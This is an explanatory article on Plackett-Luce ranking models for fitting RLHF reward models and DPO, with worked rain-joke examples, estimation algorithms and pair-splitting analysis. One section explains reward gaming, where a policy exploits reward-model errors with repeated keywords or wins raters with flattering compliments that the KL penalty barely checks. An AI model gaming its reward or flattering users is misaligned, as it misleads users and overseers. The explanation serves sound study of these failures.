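# Plackett-Luce ranking models for learning reward from human preferences, and how far such rewards can be gamed

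## What does it mean to learn a reward from rankings, and to game it?

The Plackett-Luce model is a probability model of rankings. It gives each item on a list a positive number and treats a person's ranking as a series of picks, first the best item and then the best of the rest. Items with larger numbers are more likely to be picked early. AI developers use the model to turn people's rankings of answers into scores, then train language models (the programs behind chatbots) to produce answers that score highly. The worry is that this training can produce bad answers that still score highly. How serious this problem is depends on the statistical model, the people who do the ranking, and the training that follows.

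The wider method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In reinforcement learning, a system produces an output, the output receives a number called a reward, and an algorithm adjusts the system so that highly rewarded outputs become more likely. In chess or arithmetic, a program can set the reward by a rule, such as checking who won or whether the sum is right. Nobody has such a rule for tact or humour, so RLHF uses people's judgements instead. It became widely known through ChatGPT, the chatbot OpenAI released at the end of 2022.

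Take the prompt (the request to the language model) "write a two-line joke about rain". Suppose the model produces four answers:

- The forecast joke: "They said a ten percent chance of rain. / I met all ten percent on the way to work."
- The Monday joke: "What comes after two days of rain? / Monday."
- The umbrella joke: "I own three umbrellas. / All of them live on the number 9 bus."
- The cloud joke: "Why did the cloud stay at home? / It was feeling under the weather."

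There is no correct answer here, but people will still prefer some of these to others, and those preferences are the only information available for training.

### From preferences to a trained system

RLHF begins by collecting preferences. The system being trained is called the *policy*, a term from reinforcement learning. Here it is a language model that has already learned to follow instructions by training on example answers. The policy writes several answers to each of many prompts, and human raters compare them. Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, recommends using answers from the policy itself or a closely related model, because language models differ in how they write, and comparisons of one model's answers are less useful for judging another's.

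Next, developers train a *reward model*, which is usually also a language model, altered to read a prompt and an answer and output a single number instead of text. They adjust it until its numbers agree as well as possible with the raters' comparisons. If most raters preferred the forecast joke to the cloud joke, the forecast joke should get the higher number. Only the gaps between numbers matter at this stage, because adding five points to every joke's score would not change any comparison.

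A reward model learns from rankings, but once fitted it scores each answer without comparing it to others (Xiao and Zhu, 2026, *Foundations of Large Language Models*). It can score a fifth rain joke that no rater has read. Reward models are needed because training produces far more answers than people could read.

The last step trains the policy. The policy answers prompts, the reward model scores the answers, and the learning algorithm repeatedly shifts the policy towards the kind of text that scored well. Without a constraint, this process can go badly wrong, so developers keep a frozen copy of the policy from before this step and subtract from the reward an amount that grows as the policy moves away from the copy. This movement is usually measured by the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution is from another, so the deduction is called the *KL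 penalty*. It is zero when the two models would write the same things with the same probabilities, and large when the policy often writes text that the frozen copy would hardly ever write.

*Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026), a survey of the field, describes the penalty as a way to stabilise this last step. The penalty guards against optimising the policy too far for its reward, and Lambert lists repeated text, sudden switches of language and runs of special characters among the signs that this has happened. How heavy to make it is a judgement call, because a heavy penalty holds the policy close to its starting point, which limits both the damage and the improvement.

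(Textbooks divide the procedure differently. Lambert counts the earlier instruction training as the first of three steps, and Xiao and Zhu arrive at four. The procedure is the same.)

### Three kinds of data from one joke prompt

Raters can compare the rain jokes in several ways, and the choice of format settles how much each judgement reveals.

| Format | What the rater does | A possible result | What stays unknown |
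|---|---|---|---|
| Pairwise | Picks the better of two jokes | Forecast over umbrella | Everything about the Monday and cloud jokes |
| Top-choice | Picks the best of all four | Forecast | The order of the other three |
| Full ranking | Puts all four in order | Forecast, Monday, umbrella, cloud | How large the gaps are |

A full ranking of four jokes contains six pairwise results: forecast over each of the other three, Monday over umbrella and cloud, and umbrella over cloud. A top choice contains only the first three. The extra comparisons take little extra effort to collect, but the six are less informative than six verdicts from six different people, because one rater produced them all in one sitting. A rater who dislikes puns, for example, will mark down the cloud joke in all three of its comparisons.

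All three formats are used in practice. Chat products sometimes show a user two answers side by side and ask which is better. Image generators commonly offer several pictures and let the user pick one, and Lambert's *Lecture 8* lists this among the common interfaces for collecting preferences. For InstructGPT, the 2022 model whose training became the standard recipe for RLHF, OpenAI had raters rank four to nine answers to each prompt.

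In some interfaces, raters also mark how strongly they prefer one answer, on a scale from "much better" through "about the same" to "much worse". Developers usually fit the reward model using only which answer the rater preferred.

### Why people order jokes instead of marking them

The alternative is to ask raters for marks, such as a six or an eight out of ten for the forecast joke. A generous rater and a stern one may agree about which jokes are funnier and still give different marks. The same rater may also become sterner after fifty rain jokes. Xiao and Zhu prefer rankings because it is hard to write a marking standard that all raters accept and can easily follow. Rankings don't require a common scale. The generous rater and the stern one both put the forecast joke above the cloud joke, and training the reward model requires only that ordering from them.

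A developer could instead train the policy to imitate good rain jokes written by people, but most people who can recognize a good joke can't write one. Lambert treats this gap between judging and producing as a core intuition for why preference data work so well.

A ranking always has a top item, even if none of the items is good, so four terrible jokes produce a winner just as four excellent ones do. Lambert makes the same point about answers in general, noting that the "chosen" answer is better than the alternatives shown but may still be wrong. A developer can check the answer to a factual question, but can usually check a joke only by asking more people.

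People's judgements can also be unstable, even when they rank options. Their preferences can shift during a long session, and the screen layout can influence them. A reward model fitted to such data treats every comparison as if it came from fixed preferences.

### What popularity means

*Popularity* here means how highly a population of raters ranks an answer, whether or not the answer is good by some other standard.

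Popularity depends on whose preferences are counted, so the population matters. Professional raters supply the preference data for the best-known language models, and they follow detailed instructions about what to favour. They may rank the rain jokes differently from the people who later ask a chatbot for one, and it is unclear whether their rankings reflect their own sense of humour or their reading of the instructions.

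There is more than one way to measure how highly people rank a joke. Suppose ten people rank the four jokes. Four love puns and put the cloud joke first. The other six put it last, with three putting the forecast joke first and three the Monday joke. Everyone who doesn't put the forecast joke first puts it second. The cloud joke has the most first places, with four against three each for the forecast and Monday jokes. But the forecast joke beats every other joke head to head, including the cloud joke by six votes to four. A reward model has to give each joke a single number, even though either of these two could fairly be called the most popular.

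For jokes, there may be no "other standard" besides popularity. If being funny just means making people laugh, then a joke that a broad and honest public ranks first is a good joke, and popularity is close to what the developer wanted. This is the best case for a popularity reward, and it is much weaker for medical advice, where a pleasant answer can be popular and wrong. But even a joke can win votes for reasons other than being funny.

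### Four ways to a high reward for a bad joke

*Gaming* a reward means obtaining a high reward without the quality that its designers wanted it to measure. This doesn't require any intent to deceive, because the learning algorithm makes high-scoring text more likely, including any bad jokes that score highly. A high reward can fail to reflect quality in four ways.

1. The statistical model can misread the rankings, when its assumptions about how people choose turn honest and careful rankings into the wrong scores. Raters might prefer the forecast joke to the cloud joke in most direct comparisons, and the fitted scores might still come out the other way round because of which other jokes were on offer.

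2. The reward model can err on answers unlike those in its training data, because the raters' comparisons tie its scores down only for the kinds of answer that they saw. If most of the well-liked rain jokes in the data happened to mention an umbrella, the word "umbrella" forty times over might outscore all four jokes.

3. Raters can like an answer for bad reasons, and a reward model that predicts their votes accurately will reward it for those same reasons. A rain joke that opens with a compliment on the reader's excellent sense of humour may win because of the compliment.

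4. Raters can vote dishonestly, by handing in an order that differs from their real opinion so as to change the result. The author of the umbrella joke might find the forecast joke the funniest of the four and rank it last, because it is the strongest rival.

Asking a fresh group of honest raters helps to tell these apart. They would reject the forty umbrellas, so new comparisons that include such answers can correct the reward model. But they might well be swayed by the compliment again, in which case more data of the same kind only makes the reward model reproduce their bias more accurately. Lambert lists flattery, length and tidy formatting among the biases that pass from preference data into trained models.

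When the problem is a misreading, the developer may not need new raters, because the original comparisons may already show which joke people prefer. A different statistical model or a different format for collecting the data might recover that preference. Dishonest votes can't be corrected this way, because the developer has only the false order on record. How much they matter depends on whether raters have a stake in the outcome. A contractor paid by the hour has little reason to falsely rank the forecast joke low, unlike a comedian in a public vote.

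The KL penalty depends on how far the policy moves from the frozen copy, not on how bad the resulting text is. The penalty is large for forty umbrellas in a row, because the frozen copy would almost never write that. A compliment before a joke is ordinary text, so the policy can become much more flattering while the penalty stays small.

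## How does the Plackett-Luce model assign probabilities to rankings?

The Plackett-Luce model assumes that a rater produces a ranking by picking one answer at a time. Each answer has a positive number called its *worth*, and the chance that the rater picks it next is its worth divided by the total worth of all the answers still available. Whether honest rankings lead to the right scores depends on this assumption about how people rank.

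For example, three of the rain jokes might have worths of 4 for the forecast joke (A), 2 for the umbrella joke (B) and 1 for the cloud joke (C). The total is 7, so A comes first with probability 4/7. With A gone, the total is 3, so B comes next with probability 2/3, leaving C last. The order A, B, C has probability 4/7 × 2/3 = 8/21, or about 38%. The same calculation gives the probabilities of the other five orders.

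| Ranking | First pick | Second pick | Probability | Out of 105 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 4/7 | 2/3 | 8/21 | 40 |
| A, C, B | 4/7 | 1/3 | 4/21 | 20 |
| B, A, C | 2/7 | 4/5 | 8/35 | 24 |
| B, C, A | 2/7 | 1/5 | 2/35 | 6 |
| C, A, B | 1/7 | 4/6 | 2/21 | 10 |
| C, B, A | 1/7 | 2/6 | 1/21 | 5 |

The last column adds up to 105, so the six probabilities sum to one, as they would for any worths. The probabilities of the two rankings that start with A sum to 4/7, the probability of picking A first, because their second picks have probabilities 2/3 and 1/3. In the same way, the rankings that start with B sum to 2/7 and those that start with C sum to 1/7, and 4/7 + 2/7 + 1/7 = 1. *Choosing to Rank* (Ragain and Ugander, 2019) extends this argument to lists of any length and to any rule for making the successive picks.

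If a model treats a ranking as a set of independent pairwise comparisons, the probabilities of the possible rankings do not sum to 1. For example, if all three jokes were equally good, each of the three comparisons would be a coin toss, so each of the six rankings would get probability 1/8, for a total of 6/8. The remaining 2/8 goes to circular results, such as A over B, B over C and C over A, which do not correspond to any ranking.

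For a list of n answers with worths w₁ to wₙ, written in the order in which the rater ranked them, the general formula is

P(ranking) = w₁/(w₁ + w₂ + … + wₙ) × w₂/(w₂ + … + wₙ) × … × wₙ₋₁/(wₙ₋₁ + wₙ).

The most probable ranking always lists the answers in order of worth, as *Statistical Inference for Incomplete Ranking Data* (2017) notes. Its probability can still be low. In the example, more than three in five raters would give a different order, and that much disagreement is normal under the model.

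### Scores, pairs and incomplete rankings

A reward model's scores can be negative, but worths must be positive, so an answer's worth is e raised to the power of its score. The three jokes have scores of about 1.386, 0.693 and 0.

Only the gaps between scores matter, because adding a constant to every score multiplies every worth by the same number, which then cancels in the formula. Adding 2.303 to each score changes the worths to 40, 20 and 10, but A still comes first with probability 40/70 = 4/7. A gap of 0.693 means odds of two to one, and a gap of 1.386 means four to one. Statisticians usually fix the constant by convention, for example by setting one answer's score to zero.

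With only two answers there is only one pick to make, and the formula shrinks to the *Bradley-Terry model*:

P(A over B) = w(A)/(w(A) + w(B)) = 4/6 = 2/3.

In terms of scores, the probability that A ranks above B is 1/(1 + e^−(gap)), where the gap is A's score minus B's. Elo chess ratings use the same formula in different units, with a 400-point gap corresponding to odds of ten to one.

The pairwise formula also holds inside longer rankings. In the table, A ranks above B in the first, second and fifth rows, which gives a probability of (40 + 20 + 10)/105, again 2/3. More generally, Hunter (2004) proves in *MM Algorithms for Generalized Bradley–Terry Models* that removing some answers from a Plackett-Luce ranking leaves a Plackett-Luce ranking with the same worths. The model therefore gives a ranking the same probability whether the rater saw only those answers or ranked a longer list that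 was later shortened, as *Hierarchical Partial-Order Models for Ranking* (2026) also notes. This lets a developer combine pairs from one rater with rankings of nine answers from another. These results depend on independence of irrelevant alternatives, the assumption that the odds between two answers don't depend on which other answers are available. Real choices may violate it.

Top-choice data use only the first factor of the formula. The developer has to record which jokes each rater saw, because the probability of a choice depends on the alternatives. The probability that a rater chooses A is 4/6 if she saw only A and B, but 4/7 if she saw all three jokes. In *Modelling rankings in R*, Turner, van Etten and colleagues (2018) distinguish these two kinds of incomplete ranking and note that most software handles only one.

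The basic formula also doesn't allow ties, although raters often want to call two answers "about the same". In 1970, Davidson proposed giving a tie its own probability, proportional to the square root of the product of the two worths. Turner and colleagues refit his data from taste tests of six brands of chocolate pudding and estimated that two equally good brands would tie about 27% of the time. Discarding ties would therefore lose a lot of information.

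### The same probabilities from noisy impressions

The same formula also follows from a different assumption about how the rater ranks jokes. Suppose she forms a momentary impression of each joke, equal to the joke's score plus an independent random amount, and sorts the jokes by impression, highest first. If the random amounts follow the *Gumbel distribution*, which older papers call the double exponential, her rankings have exactly the Plackett-Luce probabilities. A draw from this distribution falls below x with probability exp(−e^−x). The distribution looks like a lopsided bell curve, with very high draws more common than very low ones.

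To see why this works, we can replace each impression with e^−(impression), which reverses the order, so the highest impression becomes the smallest number. With Gumbel noise, each number is distributed like the waiting time for a random event, such as a radioactive decay, that happens at a constant rate equal to the joke's worth.

The ranking is then the order in which three clocks first ring, one for each joke, if they ring at random at average rates of 4, 2 and 1 per minute. A's clock rings first with probability 4/7, because it produces four of every seven rings on average. When it rings, the other two are no closer to ringing than they were at the start. Second place therefore depends only on their rates of 2 and 1, so B takes it with probability 2/3, which is the second factor in the formula.

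The psychologist Louis Thurstone had proposed noisy impressions in 1927, but with noise from the normal distribution, a symmetric bell curve. For pairs, the two kinds of noise give almost the same probabilities. Normal noise on a suitable scale puts A above B with probability 0.658, compared with 0.667 under Plackett-Luce, and A above C with probability 0.792, compared with 0.800. Thurstone regarded the normal curve as provisional and suggested trying others, according to Yellott (1977), in *The Relationship between Luce's Choice Axiom, Thurstone's Theory of Comparative Judgment*.

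Yellott credits Holman and Marley with discovering that Gumbel noise gives the worth-over-total rule. He adds that if the noise is independent and has the same shape for every item, several shapes reproduce the rule exactly for pairs, but only the Gumbel does once people also choose among three items. Pairwise comparisons alone therefore cannot establish that raters have Gumbel noise, while choices among three items could at least provide evidence against it.

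He also found that, among models of this noisy-impression type, only the one with Gumbel noise guarantees a simple property. Suppose a person can choose one drink from a cup of coffee, a cup of tea and a glass of milk. The chance that they choose coffee ought to stay the same if they are instead offered ten identical cups of coffee, ten of tea and ten glasses of milk, and can still choose only one drink.

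Gumbel noise also gives a simple formula for the probability of a ranking, whereas with normal noise the probability of ranking several answers is an integral with no simple formula. With Gumbel noise, sorting one set of impressions gives the same probabilities as repeatedly picking the best remaining answer with fresh impressions. Ragain and Ugander note that the two procedures generally give different probabilities for other kinds of noise.

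### Where the model came from

The mathematician Ernst Zermelo published the pairwise model in 1929, and Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry, for whom it is named, proposed it again in 1952. In 1959 the psychologist R. Duncan Luce derived from an axiom about choice the rule that an item's probability of being chosen is its worth divided by the total worth of the options. He also suggested that people rank by choosing repeatedly. Robin Plackett introduced the formula for rankings of any length in 1975. Hunter traces the name "Plackett-Luce" to a 1995 survey by John Marden.

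### Finding the scores from the rankings

So far the worths were given, but a developer has only the rankings. The usual way back is *maximum likelihood*, which means choosing the scores that make the observed rankings as probable as possible. If raters rank independently, the probability of the whole data set is the product of the probabilities of the separate rankings. Taking logarithms turns that product into a sum, the *log-likelihood*, to which every pick in every ranking contributes

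(score of the chosen answer) − ln(sum of e^score over the answers still available).

A single ranking A, B, C contributes two such terms. With the scores above they add up to ln(8/21), or about −0.965.

The log-likelihood is *concave* in the scores, which means that it is shaped like a single hill. Each term is a linear function of the scores minus the logarithm of a sum of exponentials. That logarithm curves upwards, so subtracting it bends the surface down. A sum of such terms cannot have two separate peaks, so a method that keeps climbing will not get stuck on a lower one. (The argument fails if worths are used instead of scores. If A has worth w and loses to B, which has worth 2, the contribution is ln 2 − ln(w + 2), and this curves upwards as w grows.) At the top of the hill, the number of times that raters picked each answer equals the expected number under the model.

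No formula gives the location of the peak directly, and Plackett wrote in 1975 only that numerical methods could find it. Hunter supplied a simple procedure. Start with any positive worths, then replace each answer's worth by a fraction:

- On top goes the number of rankings in which the answer did not come last.
- Underneath goes a sum over every pick at which the answer was still available. Each such pick adds one divided by the current total worth of the answers then available.

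In an idealised test, 105 raters rank the three jokes, and each order appears exactly as often as the table predicts. The calculation starts with all worths equal to 1. Joke A is first or second in 94 rankings. It is available at all 105 first picks, when the total worth is 3, and at the 45 second picks that follow a win for B or C, when the total is 2. Dividing 94 by the sum of 1/total over these picks gives A a new worth of 94/(105/3 + 45/2) = 1.63. The same step gives 1.03 for B and 0.51 for C. The procedure then repeats with the new worths until they stop changing.

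When the estimates are rescaled so that C has worth 1, A and B have worths of 3.19 and 2.02 after one round, 3.74 and 2.03 after two, and 3.91 and 2.01 after three. They converge to the true values of 4 and 2.

Each round of the procedure replaces the log-likelihood with a simpler function that equals it at the current worths and lies below it everywhere else, so moving to the simpler function's maximum never lowers the log-likelihood. Hunter calls such methods MM algorithms, for minorization-maximization. *On Sinkhorn's Algorithm and Choice Modeling* (2023) shows that this one is algebraically the same as Sinkhorn's algorithm, a standard method for rescaling the rows and columns of a table until they have the required totals.

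Hunter tested his MM algorithm on the 2002 season of NASCAR, the American stock-car series, with 36 races and 83 drivers. It converged in 26 rounds and about 0.22 million arithmetic operations, against 14.45 million for a modified Newton method, the standard alternative. MM algorithms do not always have this advantage. *Accelerated MM Algorithms for Ranking Scores Inference from Comparison Data* (2019) finds that, for this family of models, they converge at essentially the same rate as gradient descent, a step-by-step optimization method used throughout machine learning.

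Unlike average finishing place, a driver's fitted score in the racing results depends on which drivers he beat. Rusty Wallace had a slightly worse average place than Tony Stewart (13.17 against 12.61) but a higher score (2.06 against 1.83). P. Jones entered one race, came fourth, and got a score of 4.15, about twice that of Mark Martin, who had the best average place among drivers who entered all 36 races. Jones's standard error was 1.57, so the score meant little. An answer that one rater happened to rank highly can get an inflated score in the same way.

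Neural reward models don't have a separate worth parameter for each answer, so developers train them by gradient descent instead of Hunter's updates. The log-likelihood is still concave in the scores, but not in the weights of the network that produces them.

### When the best-fitting score is infinite

Before fitting his model, Hunter had to remove four drivers who came last in every race they entered. Any finite score for such a driver is too high, because lowering it always makes the results a little more probable. Similarly, any finite score is too low for an answer that always wins. Suppose ten raters all put joke A first, with B and C still at worths 2 and 1. If A has worth 4, each of those first picks has probability 4/7. At worth 97 the probability is 0.97, and at 997 it is 0.997. The probability keeps rising with A's worth but never reaches one, so the best-fitting score is infinite.

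Lester Ford gave a condition in 1957 that rules this out. For every way of dividing the answers into two groups, some answer in each group must have beaten some answer in the other. Equivalently, if you draw an arrow from the winner to the loser of every comparison, you must be able to follow arrows from any answer to any other. A single circle through all the answers is enough (with three answers, A beats B, B beats C and C beats A). When the condition holds, there is exactly one best set of scores, up to the arbitrary constant, and Hunter's algorithm finds it from any starting point.

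Preference data for language models easily fail this test. If only one rater has ranked the answers to a prompt, the top answer has won all its comparisons and the bottom answer has lost all of them. Answers to different prompts are never compared, so the data are no evidence that a rain joke with a score of 3 is better than a limerick with a score of 2. A reward model still gives finite scores that look comparable in both cases, but these come from how it generalises across answers and from the limits on its training, not from the rankings of those particular answers.

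Turner and colleagues' software remedies this for separate worths by adding an imaginary item and giving every real item half a win and half a loss against it. This connects all the items and pulls their worths towards equality. If A has beaten B ten times out of ten, plain maximum likelihood estimates A's worth as infinitely greater than B's. With the imaginary item, the ratio is about 28 to 1, so A would win 97% of the time, which is a more sensible conclusion from ten comparisons. The software adds the imaginary item by default even when the condition holds, because the pull usually makes the estimates more accurate.

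### Ranking from the top or from the bottom

A rater could also build her ranking from the bottom by throwing out the worst joke, then the worst of those left. The Plackett-Luce model does not describe this reversed process.

If A beats B two times in three, a rater who must name the worse of the two should name B two times in three. The worths for "worst" picks must therefore be the reciprocals of the originals, which are 1/4 for A, 1/2 for B and 1 for C, with a total of 7/4. To produce the ranking A, C, B, the rater first eliminates B, with probability (1/2)/(7/4) = 2/7, and then eliminates C rather than A, with probability 1/(1 + 1/4) = 4/5. The product is 8/35, or 22.9%. Picking the best first gave the same ranking a probability of 4/21, or 19.0%.

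| Ranking | Best picked first (out of 105) | Worst picked first (out of 105) |
|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 40 | 40 |
| A, C, B | 20 | 24 |
| B, A, C | 24 | 20 |
| B, C, A | 6 | 10 |
| C, A, B | 10 | 6 |
| C, B, A | 5 | 5 |

Setting the two formulas equal shows that they agree on a ranking of three answers only when the square of the middle answer's worth equals the product of the other two. They agree on A, B, C because 2 × 2 = 4 × 1, and they agree on its reverse for the same reason. They would agree on all six rankings only if all three worths were equal, which would mean that the rater had no preferences. Luce found this in 1959, and it puzzled choice theorists for some time because nothing in his axiom seems to concern direction.

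Yellott (1980), in *Generalized Thurstone Models for Ranking*, traced the effect to the asymmetry of the Gumbel distribution. Reading a ranking from the bottom is equivalent to reversing the sign of the noise, which changes the shape of a Gumbel distribution. Normal noise is symmetric, so Thurstone's model gives the same probabilities in both directions. The Gumbel is only mildly asymmetric, and for three items Yellott's computer search never found a ranking whose probability differed by more than 0.05 between the two directions. He thought a difference this small would be practically impossible to detect in an experiment.

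The gap can still affect how well a model fits. Ragain and Ugander found that models that eliminate the worst item first fit 5,000 people's rankings of ten kinds of sushi slightly better than models that pick the best item first. People may rank sushi by ruling out what they dislike, but a slightly better fit is weak evidence for that.

Developers using the standard formula should therefore ask raters to choose the best answer first, then the best of the remainder. If the interface lets raters drag answers into order, they can start from either end. For raters who start with the worst answer and work up, *Learning Rank Functionals* (2014) describes a reverse Plackett-Luce model, which treats a ranking as a series of eliminations. The choice between the two models makes little difference with three answers, but Yellott's limit of 0.05 doesn't cover longer lists, and the raters for InstructGPT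 ordered up to nine answers.

If nobody knows whether the raters ranked from best to worst or from worst to best, splitting the rankings into pairs is safer. In both columns of the table, A ranks above B in 70 of 105 cases, A above C in 84, and B above C in 70. Since the pairwise odds are the same in either direction, a Bradley-Terry model fitted to all the pairs estimates the same scores.

Mistaking the bottom of the list for the top does far more damage. The original description of the sushi data had the order backwards, and the publisher later corrected it. A reward model trained on joke rankings with the same error would give its highest scores to the jokes people liked least.

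## How are reward models and language models trained on rankings?

Developers train a neural reward model by gradient descent, adjusting the network's weights in small steps so that its scores make the raters' rankings more probable. The quantity that each step tries to reduce is called the *loss*. For one ranking of K answers to a prompt x, with y₁ the rater's favourite and y_K the last, the loss is the log-likelihood with its sign reversed:

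loss = −Σ [ s(x, yₖ) − ln( e^s(x, yₖ) + … + e^s(x, y_K) ) ], summed over the picks k = 1 to K − 1.

Here s(x, y) is the network's score for answer y to prompt x. The loss is near zero when the model gives the observed ranking a probability close to 1, and it grows as that probability falls.

### One step on a ranking of three jokes

Suppose the network currently gives the forecast joke (A), the umbrella joke (B) and the cloud joke (C) scores of 1.386, 0.693 and 0, which correspond to worths of 4, 2 and 1. A rater ranks them B, A, C. The model gave that order a probability of 8/35, so the loss is 1.476.

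At each pick, the gradient of the loss pushes the chosen answer's score up by one minus the probability the model gave it, and the score of each remaining answer down by that answer's probability.

| Joke | First pick (B from all three) | Second pick (A from A and C) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | −4/7 | +1/5 | −0.371 |
| B | +5/7 | none | +0.714 |
| C | −1/7 | −1/5 | −0.343 |

B's score rises, while A's falls slightly more than C's. Although the rater preferred A to C, A falls more because the model gave it the highest probability of being picked first and the rater picked B instead. If the step moves each score by half of its total, the scores become 1.201, 1.050 and −0.171. A still leads B after this one dissenting ranking, but the probability of the rater's ranking rises from 23% to 32%, and the loss falls to 1.125.

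The training algorithm calculates how each weight in the network affects the three scores and changes the weights accordingly. The same weights score every other joke, so an update that favours the umbrella joke also changes the scores of jokes that nobody has ranked. This is also how the reward model can learn to reward accidental features, such as the word "umbrella".

### Splitting a ranking into pairs

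For InstructGPT, OpenAI used the Bradley-Terry loss instead of this one. According to *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), OpenAI collected rankings of four to nine answers to gather comparisons faster, then split each ranking into all its pairs and averaged the loss over them. A ranking of four answers gives six pairs and a ranking of nine gives 36, so the 33,000 prompts gave between about 200,000 and 1.2 million pairs.

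When OpenAI shuffled all these pairs together, the reward model overfitted in a single pass through the data, learning the particular examples instead of a pattern that applied to new ones. In a ranking of nine, each answer appears in eight pairs, so after shuffling the model trained on the same text up to eight times. Keeping all the pairs from one prompt in the same training step solved the problem. It also reduced computation, because the network then processed each answer only once.

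The raters agreed with one another about 73% of the time. In a separate test, reward models were 72.4% accurate at predicting the preferences of raters whose data they had trained on, and 69.6% accurate for new raters.

Splitting a ranking into pairs changes the gradient a little. For the ranking B, A, C above, the three pairs push B up by 1.000, A down by 0.467 and C down by 0.533 (before averaging), so C now falls the most. The full likelihood pushes A and C down for B's surprising first place in the ratio 4 to 1, in line with their worths. The two pairs that include B push them down in the ratio 2 to 1, because under the model A had a two-thirds chance of beating B and C had a one-third chance.

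### How much a ranking is worth

Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023), in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, analysed both the full likelihood and pair-splitting. They assumed that raters follow the Plackett-Luce model and that an answer's score is a weighted sum of fixed features, which is like training only the last layer of a network. Under these assumptions, both methods converge on the true weights as rankings accumulate, provided that the comparisons cover all the features. With enough data, the full likelihood gives estimates with smaller variance, because it uses the exact probability of the whole ranking, whereas pair-splitting treats overlapping pairs as independent.

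Their guarantee for limited data instead favors pair-splitting, because the error bound for the full likelihood contains an extra factor of K². They think this factor comes from a loose proof, and their simulations support that view. With three random features and 10 to 500 rankings, the full likelihood had a smaller error than pair-splitting for rankings of both four and nine answers, and its advantage was greater with nine.

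Their variance formulas give numbers for the simple case where the answers are equally good and each has its own score. The table shows how many separate pairwise verdicts, each from a different rater, are needed to estimate the scores as precisely as one ranking does.

| Answers ranked | Pairs contained | Full likelihood | Split into pairs | Top choice only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 2.33 | 2.25 | 1.33 |
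| 4 | 6 | 3.83 | 3.60 | 1.50 |
| 9 | 36 | 12.34 | 10.80 | 1.78 |

A ranking of nine answers contains 36 pairs but only about as much information as 12 independent pairwise comparisons. Splitting the ranking into pairs wastes an eighth of that information, and splitting a ranking of four wastes about 6%. Most of the gain therefore comes from asking for a ranking, and the choice of loss function adds a little more.

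The table also gives a break-even point for labelling time. Ranking four answers is worthwhile if it takes a rater less time than about four separate comparisons. It probably does, since four separate comparisons mean reading eight answers. With nine answers the benefit is less clear, because people struggle to hold that many in mind, and tired raters make mistakes that the calculation does not account for. Zhu and colleagues cite advice to compare no more than seven options at once.

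The full likelihood has this advantage only if the Plackett-Luce model is right, and it can fail, for instance, when a list contains near-duplicates.

More accurate score estimates don't guarantee a better policy. Zhu and colleagues construct an example with four possible answers in which the fitted scores become accurate for the comparisons that the data cover well. However much data the developer collects, a policy that always gives the highest-scoring answer still falls short of the best policy by at least 0.1 on average. They recommend choosing answers by a cautious lower estimate of the score, which penalises answers that the data rarely cover. The problem and the remedy apply to both pairs and full rankings.

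### Training the policy without a reward model

*Direct preference optimization* (DPO) fits the policy to the preferences without a separate reward model. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) derives the method for pairs and then for full rankings.

They start from the usual goal of the last training step, which is to maximise the average reward minus β times the KL divergence from the frozen copy. The number β sets how heavy the KL penalty is. For any reward r(x, y), the policy that does best at this is

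π(y|x) = π₀(y|x) × e^(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x),

where π₀(y|x) is the probability that the frozen copy gives answer y. The best policy multiplies each of the frozen copy's probabilities by a factor that grows with the reward, then divides by Z(x) so that the results sum to one. Z(x) is a sum over every possible answer to the prompt, which makes it far too expensive to compute.

Solving the equation for the reward gives

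r(x, y) = β ln( π(y|x)/π₀(y|x) ) + β ln Z(x).

Any policy therefore implies a reward, up to the unknown term β log Z(x). An answer's worth is e raised to the power of its reward, which is (π/π₀)^β × Z(x)^β.

These worths can now go into the Plackett-Luce formula. At the first pick, the top of the fraction is the winner's worth and the bottom is the total worth of all K answers. All the answers respond to the same prompt, so their worths share the factor Z(x)^β, which cancels. It cancels at every later pick too, because the remaining worths still share it. If a ranking mixed rain jokes with limericks written for another prompt, the factors would differ and would not cancel. Once the factor cancels, we get the ranking loss from the start of this section, with β ln(π/π₀) in place of the reward model's score. The developer can compute this from the policy and the frozen copy alone.

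For example, suppose β is 1 and the policy has become twice as likely as the frozen copy to write joke A, equally likely to write B and half as likely to write C. The implied worths are then 2, 1 and 1/2. These are in the same proportions as 4, 2 and 1, so the ranking A, B, C again has probability 8/21.

Rafailov and colleagues also prove that the arbitrary constant in each prompt's scores does not affect the best policy, so this kind of training does not need comparisons between answers to different prompts.

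In practice β is often small. At the default of 0.1, an implied worth ratio of 4 to 1 means that A's probability relative to C's must have grown by a factor of 4¹⁰, or about a million. A language model builds an answer from many small pieces of text, called tokens, so the change per token can be much smaller. Over 50 tokens, an average increase of about 32% per token is enough.

The DPO loss depends only on how the answers' probabilities change relative to one another, so it can fall even while every ranked answer becomes less likely and the policy shifts probability to text that nobody ranked. Some developers therefore add a small amount of ordinary supervised training on the top answer.

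### Ranked training in practice

Several other methods from the same period also train a policy on longer lists. RRHF (2023) penalises the policy when its likelihoods disagree with the ranking, according to *Divergence based Ranked Preference Alignment for LLMs* (Haldar, Xing and Song, 2026). Preference Ranking Optimization (PRO, 2023) applies the Plackett-Luce series of picks to the policy's own likelihoods. LiPO (2024) borrows from research on ordering whole pages of search results, and gives more weight to pairs whose swap would damage the list more.

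Haldar and colleagues compared the ranking form of DPO with the pairwise form. Their data contained five answers to each prompt, ranked by an existing reward model instead of people. They used Spearman's correlation, which is 1 for a perfect match and 0 for no relation, to measure how well the order of the policy's likelihoods matched the target ranking. On a Qwen model with half a billion parameters, the correlation was 0.031 before training, 0.100 after pairwise DPO and 0.113 after ranked DPO. Ranked DPO also scored about 0.005 higher than pairwise DPO on each of the two other models. Both methods had the same number of training steps, but each ranked step used the order of five answers, so the comparison does not show which is better for the same amount of labelling.

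The choice of ranking loss made more difference. Haldar and colleagues propose a family of losses that push high-ranked and low-ranked answers apart, with extra weight on answers far apart in the ranking. The best of these reached 0.165 on the same Qwen model. They also had a language model compare answers from four models before and after training. Models trained with ranked DPO won between 49% and 69% of these comparisons, and the largest did no better than its original version. These were the lowest win rates of the four ranking methods, which also included two of Haldar and colleagues' own losses and a Mallows-type objective based on distances between rankings.

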